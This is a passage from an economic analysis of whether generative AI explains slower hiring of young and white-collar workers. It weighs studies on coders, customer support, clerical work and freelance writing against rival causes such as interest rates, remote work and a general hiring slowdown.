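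Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adding controls to their estimate. A control for degrees, for example, in effect compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones that employ a similar share of graduates. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026:

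| Control added | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Suitability for home working | 17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees together | 8.0 | 5.7 |

The true gap probably lies within about two standard errors of each estimate. With all three controls, that range runs from a gap of about 19 points to a gain of about 3 points, so the estimate is compatible with both no gap and the original gap.

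### Higher interest rates

Firms expand more slowly when borrowing costs more. If higher interest rates caused the gap, it should have opened in early 2022, affected the occupations most sensitive to rates, and narrowed after rates stopped rising. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

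The starting date fits. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) analysed 238 million US job adverts and found that adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. Both economists work at Google, which sells AI, but researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have since found similar timing with a different measure of exposure.

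Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that firms could have reorganised so fast. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies. They point out that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

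They argue that a general hiring freeze could also explain the age pattern. Imagine an occupation with 100 workers of every age from 22 to 65, in which employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 300, because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. A freeze on all hiring therefore shrinks only the youngest group, which weakens the argument that a general shock would have hurt older workers too.

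But in this example, a one-year hiring freeze would shrink the youngest group by a quarter, and the shortfall would stay that size for four years, until the people who weren't hired would have turned 26. The measured gap has widened steadily, so the slowdown in hiring must have lasted much longer than a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that need no degree, where exposed and unexposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new entrants.

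The claim that exposed occupations are more sensitive to interest rates is harder to defend. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that these occupations are less sensitive on average. Construction, for instance, depends heavily on interest rates but has little exposure to AI. That lower sensitivity is why controlling for interest rates hardly changes the gap. However, the sensitivity scores come from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and do not separate workers by age. They could easily miss what happened to young office workers in 2022.

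In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker found that industries highly exposed to AI do not usually react more than others to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Even so, such changes up to 2023 might account for as much as a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025, or about 3 points of the 12% decline. Tucker found no evidence that these changes could explain the sudden drop in hires after ChatGPT's release.

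Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, give interest rates a much larger role. They studied unemployment insurance claims, and once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, the extra effect after ChatGPT's release almost disappeared. But rates were low for almost all the years before the release and high for most of the time since, so a regression can barely separate the effect of rates from the effect of the release. The claims also cover workers of all ages, and many new graduates cannot claim.

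Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Economists writing in ProMarket used this gap to separate the effect of higher rates from that of ChatGPT, and found little evidence that ChatGPT affected Swedish job adverts.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for changes that affected each firm as a whole, the relative decline for exposed young workers became statistically significant only in 2024. They think factors other than AI at least partly caused the earlier decline. Rising interest rates may well have started it, but they don't explain well why it continued into 2026, long after rates had peaked.

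### Trends that began before ChatGPT

The reversal of pandemic hiring explains only the first part of the fall in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, for workers aged 22 to 25, the position of these occupations relative to others improved by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It was back where it started by November 2022 and has since dropped by roughly another 17 points. If firms were only undoing their pandemic hiring, it should have stayed at its old level.

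The pace of the decline supports the AI explanation less well. The decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release: it averaged 5.4 points a year before (13 points in about 29 months) and 4.7 points a year after (17 points in 43 months). It might have been expected to stop, and AI could have kept it going, but so could another slow change, such as the spread of remote work.

The evidence counts against overhiring by technology firms as an explanation. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the Stanford estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. These results also count against another possible cause that Frank and colleagues suggest, a 2022 change in US tax law that made firms spread the deduction for software developers' pay over five years.

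Their evidence shows that the market for work exposed to AI was weakening before ChatGPT's release. Unemployment claims in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after the release, though some of the rise was a return to normal from an unusually low point. Their data on graduates are more relevant to people starting work. In 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, the classes of 2021 and 2022 took fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began months before the release. Graduates were also getting fewer better-paid jobs in general, which suggests a wider problem than exposure to AI.

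### Remote work

Remote work could also explain the fall in hiring. Beginners learn partly by watching experienced colleagues, so firms whose staff work from home may see less value in hiring them. Many jobs that people can do at home are also exposed to AI, which makes the effects of remote work and AI easy to confuse. If remote work were the real cause, controlling for it should remove most of the gap between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, and hiring of young workers should not have fallen much in exposed jobs done in person.

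In the Stanford data, the gap remained at 15 to 17 points after accounting for remote work, depending on how remote work was measured. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed occupations that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

Lambert and Schindler reached a different result with LinkedIn profiles and job adverts, where accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this method as closely as they could with payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The two teams define juniors differently, one by the seniority of the job and the other by the worker's age, which might explain some of the disagreement. Remote work is probably not the whole explanation, but these results do not rule out that it contributed.

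### More graduates and the education control

More graduates would make it harder for each of them to find work and should lower starting pay, but would not normally reduce the number of young people in graduate occupations. That number has fallen, and starting pay for young hires shows no clear relationship with AI exposure, so greater competition among graduates does not seem to explain the fall.

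Changes in education could also reduce hiring of young workers. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so employers may find recent graduates less prepared. Tucker mentions rising education levels among workers in exposed occupations, which could mean more people start these careers later. Either change would reduce hiring of young workers in occupations that employ many graduates, even if AI had no effect.

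The control for degrees is the most important in the table because it cuts the gap from 17.9 to 9.1 points. How to interpret the smaller figure depends on why graduates are doing badly. If the pandemic or something else unrelated to AI harmed their prospects, education is a confounder, a separate cause that happens to accompany AI exposure. Controlling for degrees removes its effect, so 9.1 points is the better estimate.

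But if AI replaces the codified knowledge that people learn at university, education is part of how AI hurts young workers' job prospects. Controlling for education would then be like estimating how rain affects road accidents while controlling for how wet the road is. The estimate would leave out much of the effect, and the original 17.9 would be closer to the truth.

The data partly support both views. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment rose in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed. Problems specific to graduates can't easily explain that difference. But where more than 70% have degrees, employment fell overall and differed little by exposure, as it would if the whole graduate job market were weak.

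Frank and colleagues tested the second view more directly by scoring university courses on how closely they matched tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates of the most exposed courses found jobs faster, though they should have struggled more if AI had made their knowledge less valuable. The difference was small, and the syllabuses dated from 2017 or earlier, so this is only modest evidence against education as a channel.

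More payroll data of the same kind would not settle the question. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so that group has nothing comparable to a highly exposed graduate occupation such as software development. Comparing the two by regression therefore requires assumptions, which is one reason the estimates with the control are so uncertain.

### A general slowdown in hiring

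Both hiring and departures have fallen across the US labour market since 2022. Fortune reports that Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees new entrants' difficulties as a feature of this "low-hire, low-fire" market. If he is right, similar gaps should have appeared in earlier slumps, before generative AI existed.

They did. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied today's exposure scores to industries during the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath. They measured how much further young workers' employment in exposed industries fell behind other industries than older workers' did. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes:

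| Change in employment | 2001 episode | 2008–09 episode | Since 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Extra loss for young workers in exposed industries | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

A gap of this size can therefore be explained without AI. Young people in these industries seem to suffer more than others whenever firms stop hiring.

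The recent episode is still unusual because the gap is as large as those that opened around earlier recessions, but there has been no recession this time. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, whereas their employment now appears to have held steady or risen slightly. Meng and Chen also examined 30 periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the recession, and in nearly all of them the figure was between −8 and +8 points.

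That makes an ordinary slowdown a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't show that AI exposure is the reason. When Meng and Chen randomly shuffled exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, about 12% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the actual one, so something else about those sectors could be responsible.

In their second source, the monthly household survey, the decline appears later. Exposed young workers were 2 points behind between November 2022 and June 2025, but 13 points behind between July 2025 and September 2026. A late decline would fit the spread of AI better than it fits interest rates. However, the survey could have missed an early gap of up to about 11 points, and the later estimate shrinks to 2 points when every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally.

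Evidence from job adverts favours the general slowdown as the explanation. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, adverts for junior posts should have fallen faster than those for senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that in occupations exposed to AI, junior and senior adverts fell roughly in parallel, and junior adverts stabilised sooner. Wang, Wei and Wang found that firms moved their senior recruitment away from exposed work earlier than their junior recruitment (*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, 2026). Adverts are an imperfect guide to hiring, though, especially if AI makes it easier for employers to advertise posts they have little intention of filling.

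### Firms that recruit people to introduce AI

A more direct test, as in the Danish study, is to compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) makes this comparison using LinkedIn records of employment at 281,111 US firms.

No public register lists which firms use AI, so they inferred it from job adverts:

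1. They searched nearly 199 million adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", and found 603,152 matches.
2. They had a language model read the matches and pick out jobs that involved introducing or running generative AI in a firm's own work. This left 131,845 adverts.
3. They counted any firm with at least one such advert as an adopter, which gave 10,433 firms, or 3.7% of the total.

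Employees' own job descriptions support this classification. After ChatGPT's release, mentions of generative AI increased much more at adopters than elsewhere.

Junior employment followed parallel paths at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at adopters relative to the other firms, by about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment did not diverge in this way. The result held when Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole workforce equally. The fall came mainly from slower hiring and was larger in occupations with high exposure to AI. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' job adverts for juniors, but not in those for seniors. This evidence is statistically weaker.

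They also tested two of the rival explanations. Past surprises in monetary policy had not affected junior employment more at firms that adopted AI than at other firms. The decline also remained when they compared firms within the same industry to account for the technology boom and bust.

The timing does not fit well with a simple explanation in which AI takes over juniors' work. Only about 30 firms a month posted their first advert for AI specialists before 2023, so roughly 95% of adopters posted theirs after the decline in junior employment had begun. Firms may have used AI before advertising for specialists, or cut hiring because they expected AI to improve. Hosseini and Lichtinger think the explanation based on expectations is plausible, and note that the decline could be temporary if those expectations were too high. A separate comparison based on the date of each firm's first advert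 fits the AI explanation better, showing no significant difference in the eight quarters before the advert and a fall of 8% in the eight quarters after it.

In Sweden, Lodefalk and co-authors (2026, cited in Hosseini and Lichtinger) similarly found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers.

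The Danish workplace comparison found no such effect. It ruled out a relative fall of more than about 4% in early-career workers' share of jobs, which is less than half the American estimate, so imprecision alone does not explain the difference.

Both results could be correct, however, because the two studies measure different things. The Danish study compared workplaces where employers encouraged chatbot use with those where they didn't, and the American study identified the few firms that recruit people to build AI into their operations. A firm could encourage everyone to use a chatbot without changing whom it hires, while one that redesigns its work around AI might need fewer junior workers.

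The American firms that adopted AI may also have been changing in other ways. They had 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms, and over half were in information or professional services. A company that decides to employ fewer, more senior staff might recruit AI specialists as part of the same plan. Comparing juniors with seniors inside a firm would not remove the effect of that decision. The Danish workplaces were more alike than the American firms.

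Even at face value, the American result accounts for only a small part of the national decline. Adopters have about 16% of the jobs in the data, but a smaller share of their staff are juniors, so they hold roughly an eighth of all junior jobs. A 9% loss at these firms is therefore about 1% of junior jobs overall. Like the Danish study, this one would miss cuts that adopters and other firms both made. It also counts firms as non-adopters if their staff use AI without a formal programme. If AI explains most of the fall in young people's hiring, most of its effect must have come through cuts that the study doesn't capture.

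## Jobs in software, customer support and office work

Programmers use AI more than almost anyone else, so if AI is displacing people, the effect should appear early in their jobs. Support agents and office clerks also do much of their work in text, but AI's effect is harder to test in the rest of office work than in software. Clerical jobs had been shrinking for decades before chatbots, and hiring in many office industries boomed during the pandemic and then fell back.

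### Software: what the tools do

Early coding assistants suggested code while a programmer worked. In one study, programmers using one of these assistants, GitHub Copilot, finished tasks 56% faster, and less experienced programmers gained the most, according to SIEPR. A separate study found effects of 10% to 30%, depending on the firm. Since Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, programmers have also been able to describe what they want in plain language and leave much of the coding to the software.

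Tools that make programmers faster could either reduce or increase the number of programming jobs. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that better tools have so far increased it, because they made software cheaper and better and led to new products that people wanted. In the terms of the tax-return example, demand was elastic enough to outweigh the labour saved.

### The Federal Reserve study of coders

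The most careful test of overall coder employment is *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), by Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board. They used the monthly US household survey and defined coders by O\*NET's rating of how important programming is to each occupation. The group includes statisticians and physicists as well as software developers and database administrators, and makes up about 3.7% of US employment.

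Programmers are a useful group to study because they rank as highly exposed to AI on different measures. Crane and Soto compared the beta score with a measure based on Claude usage and found that only about half of the employment in the most exposed fifth on one was also in the most exposed fifth on the other. Among programmers, more than 98% of employment was in the most exposed fifth on both.

Before ChatGPT's release, the number of coders grew by almost 5% a year, compared with about 1.3% for private employment as a whole. Afterwards, the number of coders grew by only about 1% a year. In industries where more than a tenth of staff are coders, growth dropped from about 6% to roughly zero.

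Some of that slowdown has nothing to do with coders as such. If software firms shrink because customers spend less online after the pandemic, they will employ fewer programmers, and also fewer accountants and receptionists. To remove this effect, Crane and Soto calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if every industry had kept the same proportion of coders:

$$\text{expected growth} = \sum_i s_i\, g_i$$

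Here $s_i$ is the share of all coders who work in industry $i$, and $g_i$ is the growth of that industry's other employment. Suppose half of all coders work in banks, where other employment grows by 2%, and half in software firms, where it grows by 6%. The expected growth in the number of coders is then 4%. If the number grows by only 1%, the 3-point shortfall must come from something that affects coders differently from their colleagues.

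By this measure, annual growth in coders' employment has been about 3.2 percentage points lower since ChatGPT's release. For the occupations least exposed to AI, the same calculation showed a change in growth of 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, but leaving out 2022 and 2023 gave a fall of about 1 point.

Starting from 5.8 million coders, three years of growth reduced by 3 points comes to roughly 500,000 jobs:

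$$5.8 - 5.8 \times 0.97^3 \approx 0.5 \text{ million}$$

These are jobs that were never added, since the number of coders has kept rising. Crane and Soto refuse to call them jobs that AI has eliminated, because many would-be coders have found other work, some of it probably using the same skills, and the estimate leaves out any extra demand for labour that AI creates elsewhere.

Crane and Soto applied their method to bank tellers, whose numbers stayed flat from about 1980 as cash machines spread. It showed a large negative shock, because the number of tellers would have grown dramatically if they had kept their share of bank staff. The method can therefore detect when machines take over an occupation's tasks, but it misses jobs that the same machines add by making the whole industry grow.

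### How far AI explains the slowdown

The result depends on the assumption that an industry in trouble cuts all its occupations in proportion. That may be wrong for software. Developers mostly build products that will earn money later, so a firm facing higher interest rates could stop hiring them while keeping its sales staff. The 2022 change in US tax law also made developers especially more expensive. Crane and Soto found a similar slowdown, of 3 points a year, in industries with few coders. They think the tax change should matter less there, so the finding is some evidence against the tax explanation.

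Before ChatGPT, the number of coders was already growing about 1 point a year more slowly than expected given the industries they worked in, and 2.4 points more slowly in industries where coders make up more than a tenth of the staff. The estimate of 3.2 points is the further slowdown relative to that trend, assuming the trend would otherwise have continued unchanged.

It is unclear whether the timing fits AI. On Crane and Soto's chart, the gap between actual and expected employment widens significantly only in mid-2024, which would fit AI if firms needed time to adopt it. But a statistical test put the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test could not separate the end of the pandemic from the arrival of AI, though their monthly samples are too small to confirm this. The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. Making the group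 a quarter larger or smaller removed statistical significance in about half of the specifications.

Total employment in the industries that rely on coders is almost exactly what it would be if its pre-pandemic growth had continued. A correction after overhiring would produce that result even without AI. It would not so easily explain why coders make up a smaller share of those industries' staff, which is the best evidence that something specific to programming has changed.

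Pay has not fallen along with employment. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022, though the average could hide a fall in pay if the workforce had become more senior. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that advertised pay for software jobs was about 2.1% higher in December 2025 than a year earlier.

### Young developers and the recovery in adverts

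SIEPR's charts of ADP payroll records show that employment of young software developers has fallen since late 2022, while employment of older developers has held steady or grown. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall among young developers at 20%. Total developer employment could still have grown. If one developer in ten were young, a 20% fall among them would reduce the total by 2%, less than half of coders' former annual job growth.

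Firms have good reason to reduce staff through ordinary turnover rather than layoffs. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter that expects AI to spread gradually, argues that firms that dismiss experienced engineers lose the tacit knowledge they need to use AI well. Layoffs also require severance pay and damage morale, while turnover would bring the same reduction within a few years.

Job adverts since 2025 have been more encouraging for software developers. Indeed Hiring Lab found that US adverts for developers rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Claude Code appeared, and June 2026, while adverts in general fell by 7%. The rise began from a very low level, and developer adverts were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level at the end of it.

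The recovery in job adverts extends beyond software. Between May 2022 and May 2026, adverts fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but in the last year of that period the same occupations recovered most. This is some of the better evidence that AI creates work, since it is consistent with better tools making more projects worth doing. But the occupations whose adverts had fallen furthest also had the most room to recover, with or without Claude Code, and the job site Indeed warns against treating the timing of the recovery as proof. Software's share of adverts rose in most of the large economies Indeed studied, but not in Germany or France.

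Beginners seem to have gained little from the recovery. Senior posts accounted for 71% of the increase in developer adverts between May 2025 and May 2026, so only 29 of every 100 additional adverts were open to people without much experience. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% of the increase, with some overlap with senior posts. The mix of adverts may not have changed, though, because senior posts could already have made up 71% of the total.

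More recent figures suggest that the recovery may have slowed. In November, Rachitsky (2026) reported in *State of the tech job market* that demand for engineers had stalled, openings for designers were at a record low, and technology companies were hiring mostly outside software. He used data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide and on US hiring. His data on openings cover only technology companies, whereas Indeed's adverts come from every kind of employer, so both sources could be right.

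AI companies aren't hiring enough programmers to make much difference. Crane and Soto put the combined staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at under 15,000. Even six times that number, to allow for start-ups and the AI groups at other large firms, would be less than 2% of American coders.

### Customer support

In customer support, some companies give their agents an AI assistant, and others let a chatbot answer customers directly. The best-known study, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, examined an assistant at a large call centre. According to SIEPR, the assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average and by 30% among novices and less skilled agents. Highly skilled agents got no faster, and the quality of their answers dropped slightly. The study was not a randomised trial, but the company introduced the tool to different agents at different times,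 which gave the researchers a comparison group.

A 15% productivity gain matters more for jobs in customer support than in software, because demand for support is probably inelastic. Customers call when something goes wrong, and they won't call much more often just because each call costs the company less. If 1,000 agents deal with a fixed number of problems, a 15% gain means that 870 can do the same work. A call centre that loses 30% of its staff a year could make that reduction in about five months by not replacing those who leave, without dismissing anybody.

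As in software, employment of young customer service representatives in the ADP records has fallen since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older ones has not. Chatbots that talk to customers may be the reason, because they first take over the simple questions that companies normally give to new recruits.

It isn't certain that AI is responsible. In Denmark, young people's employment in customer support also fell, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots. But Humlum and Vestergaard's survey asked about chatbots that employees use, so it provides little evidence about software that talks to customers in an employee's place. Firms can also move support jobs abroad, which removes them from American payrolls just as automation does.

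Some firms have gone too far in replacing support staff with AI and have had to reverse their decisions. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting human support staff again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew a plan to cut 45 support jobs in August 2025, weeks after announcing it alongside a new voice bot, and admitted the roles were still needed. Two cases don't establish how often this happens, but they show that company announcements about jobs replaced by AI are a poor measure of permanent job losses.

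Much of the displacement might occur in countries that American and European data don't cover, since many companies buy customer support from contractors in India and the Philippines and can reduce a contract more easily than their own staff. In 2024 the Philippine outsourcing industry's trade association counted about 1.8 million jobs, slightly more than the year before. That total is only weakly reassuring about call-centre jobs, because it also includes back-office and IT work and predates most of the voice systems that can hold a telephone conversation.

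### Finance, telecoms and administration

Until the autumn of 2026, most claims about AI's effect on particular industries concerned technology. In August, Goldman Sachs described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". According to a Goldman note that circulated on social media in late October, the effect had spread to finance, telecoms, technical services and administration, where more exposed industries now tended to have higher unemployment (Wilkins, *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, 2026). By early December, Goldman strategist Sarah Dong was also listing marketing, graphic design and customer service among the industries in difficulty (Wilkins, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, 2026).

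A pattern across industries is weaker evidence than the coder study, which compared coders with their own colleagues, because finance and telecoms differ from restaurants and building firms in many ways besides AI. Goldman's note is also hard to reconcile with figures for occupations. SIEPR found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. SIEPR's figures are some months older than Goldman's, so they would miss a recent change, but a few months of worse job figures in four industries should not count for much yet.

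The first of Wilkins's articles also describes an analysis by the researcher Eric Basmajian. In information, professional services and finance, the heaviest adopters of AI, productivity growth rose from a trend of 2.2% to 5.0% after 2022. AI could explain the rise, but so could job cuts unrelated to AI, because productivity is output divided by labour. For example, if output grows by 3% a year in both cases, productivity rises by about 2.2% when employment grows by 0.8%, and by about 5% when employment falls by 2%. Firms shedding staff they had overhired in 2021 would therefore produce the same numbers as firms replacing staff with software. The *Financial Times* raised a similar objection, according to Wilkins.

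Clerical work poses the opposite difficulty, because its decline began decades ago. In testimony to the US Senate's labour committee, Heck described secretarial, bookkeeping, office management and customer service jobs as gateways from low-paid work to better jobs. Five of the ten largest occupations with high AI exposure are gateway jobs, and official projections show demand for all five falling over the next decade. But computers were already taking over filing and bookkeeping in the 1980s, so a forecast of further decline isn't evidence that AI has accelerated it. Heck is also concerned that people might learn less from the jobs that survive, and so be less able to move up, though this is harder to measure.

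### Men and women in exposed jobs

Women work in more exposed occupations than men on average, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, partly because they hold most secretarial and administrative jobs. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, compared US employment in 2017–19 with employment between January 2023 and June 2026. The figures below are estimates for occupations at either end of Pew's exposure scale:

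| AI exposure score | Change in men's employment | Change in women's employment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.9% | −0.1% | −2.6% |
| 3.5 | +17.8% | +0.5% | +9.3% |

Overall, employment grew in occupations exposed to AI and shrank in unexposed ones, the opposite of what widespread displacement would produce. Men accounted for nearly all of that growth, and Pew attributes the gap between men and women largely to workers without a bachelor's degree.

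These figures can't isolate the effect of AI because the comparison starts at least three years before ChatGPT's release. It therefore includes the pandemic boom in technology hiring and the long decline of clerical work. Secretaries and software developers can have similar exposure scores, but before AI, secretarial jobs were already declining while software jobs were growing fast. If women are concentrated in shrinking occupations and men in growing ones, a gap like Pew's would appear even if AI had no effect.

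### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it should have. RAISE US is a non-profit that helps workers train for an economy with AI, backed by two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). RAISE US therefore has some interest in the problem being serious, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

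*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on research that compares current white-collar employment with its growth trend from 2005 to 2019. If that trend had continued, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, or 4.5% less. The researchers think the gap exists because firms have been hiring fewer people, not because of layoffs. They caution that AI may not account for all of it, because higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

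The size of the gap depends heavily on which years set the trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Burning Glass's own chief economist, Levanon, instead extends the 2015 to 2019 growth rate of 1.9% a year and finds a shortfall of about 3 million jobs, or 8%. Its figures seem to cover a somewhat larger group of jobs, but that explains only a little of the difference. The trend is lower over the longer period because it includes the 2008–09 recession, while the shorter period covers only years of growth.

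Small differences in the assumed growth rate add up over time. In a sector with 30 million jobs in 2019, growth of 1.9% a year would give 34.2 million by 2026, and growth of 1.5% would give 33.3 million, which changes the number of missing jobs by more than 900,000.

An earlier gap of this kind shrank when economists examined it. In April 2023 the whole US economy seemed to be missing 4.5 million jobs compared with its path before the pandemic. A Chicago Fed analysis that year found that about 3.5 million of them came from assuming that unemployment would have kept falling, and labour force participation would have kept improving, as they had before 2020. Unemployment can't fall for ever, so the bank's economists called the word "missing" a misnomer. Levanon's estimate is the more open to this objection, because it relies entirely on the last years of a long expansion.

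White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or 2%, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This fall is harder to dismiss than the 1.5 million because it doesn't depend on an assumed trend, and because a fall lasting more than three years outside a recession is unusual. Its cause is as uncertain as that of the fall in young people's hiring. One further result in the report does suggest that AI is involved. In industries that use AI widely, the share of adverts for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while elsewhere it had hardly changed. The effect is small, however. If entry-level posts normally made up 20% of adverts, their share would have slipped to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

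The table grades the link to AI by how well each comparison deals with other causes:

| Industry or group | Measured change | Period | Source | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders, all ages | Growth 3.2 points a year slower, relative to their industries | November 2022 to early 2026 | Crane and Soto | Moderate: specific to the occupation, but began losing ground earlier |
| Young developers and support agents | Employment down, while older colleagues' held steady or grew | November 2022 to 2026 | SIEPR | Moderate: fits the theory, but so does a general slowdown in hiring |
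| Software adverts | Up almost 15%, still 27.5% below February 2020 | February 2025 to June 2026 | Indeed Hiring Lab | Weak: coincides with new AI tools, but follows a deep slump |
| Finance, telecoms, technical services, administration | Higher unemployment in more exposed industries | Autumn 2026 | Goldman Sachs, reported by Wilkins | Weak: industries differ in many other ways |
| Large clerical and support occupations | Falling demand projected | Next decade | Heck | Weak: clerical decline began long before generative AI |
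| Most exposed occupations | Men's employment up 17.8%, women's up 0.5% | 2017–19 to 2023–26 | Smith | Very weak: includes years before ChatGPT |
| White-collar jobs | Down 700,000 | Since April 2023 | Irwin and Brown | Weak: interest rates and overhiring also fit |
| White-collar jobs | 1.5 million below the 2005–19 trend | To late 2026 | Irwin and Brown | Weak: the size depends on the trend chosen |

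## Freelance and contract work: translation, writing, illustration and driving

Payroll records cover employees, so they miss most translators, illustrators and ride-hailing drivers, who usually work for themselves. AI may also affect these people sooner. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out that employment contracts adjust slowly and bundle many tasks, such as answering emails, attending meetings and managing people. A company that starts using software to write its product descriptions can stop ordering them from a freelancer, but a marketing assistant on staff who spends a fifth of the week writing them still has other work to do.

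### Writing and images on freelance platforms

Upwork is one of the largest websites where clients hire freelancers for short, mostly remote jobs. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the work histories of about 80,000 freelancers on the site from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who offered writing, proofreading and copy-editing with freelancers in less affected occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release. They made the same comparison for designers, image editors and artists before and after April 2022, when OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2.

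After ChatGPT's release, writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group. Designers and artists saw falls of 2.1% and 5.2%. The affected and comparison groups had followed similar paths beforehand, and the losses grew over the following months. Coincidence is a less likely explanation because the two kinds of work show nearly the same result at different dates.

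The 2% probably understates the fall in jobs. Hui and colleagues also found that a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month dropped by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth, and that writers who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Combining the two gives:

$$1 - 0.90 \times 0.953 \approx 0.14$$

By this rough calculation, writers lost about 14% of their jobs. The 2% comes from a scale that Hui and colleagues used because logarithms are undefined for months with no jobs. Most months in their data had no jobs, so a change on that scale is not a true percentage. The earnings figure has the same problem. The sample also leaves out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023, including writers who gave up altogether.

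Hui and colleagues could not tell whether writers got fewer jobs each because clients wanted less writing or because ChatGPT had allowed more people to offer it. Job posts are a better guide to demand because clients write them. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) examined posts on a large freelance platform. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* gives the sample as 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that AI could easily do had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that needs more manual skill. Posts for writing fell most. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

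Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* that the supply of freelancers fell along with demand and completed transactions, in both text and programming work. An influx of new writers therefore doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

The evidence on programming is less consistent. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which web developers completed more tasks and earned more after ChatGPT's release, while translators completed fewer and earned less. The conflicting findings on programming could still both be true, because if the number of jobs falls by 10% and a fifth of the freelancers leave, those who stay have 12.5% more work each.

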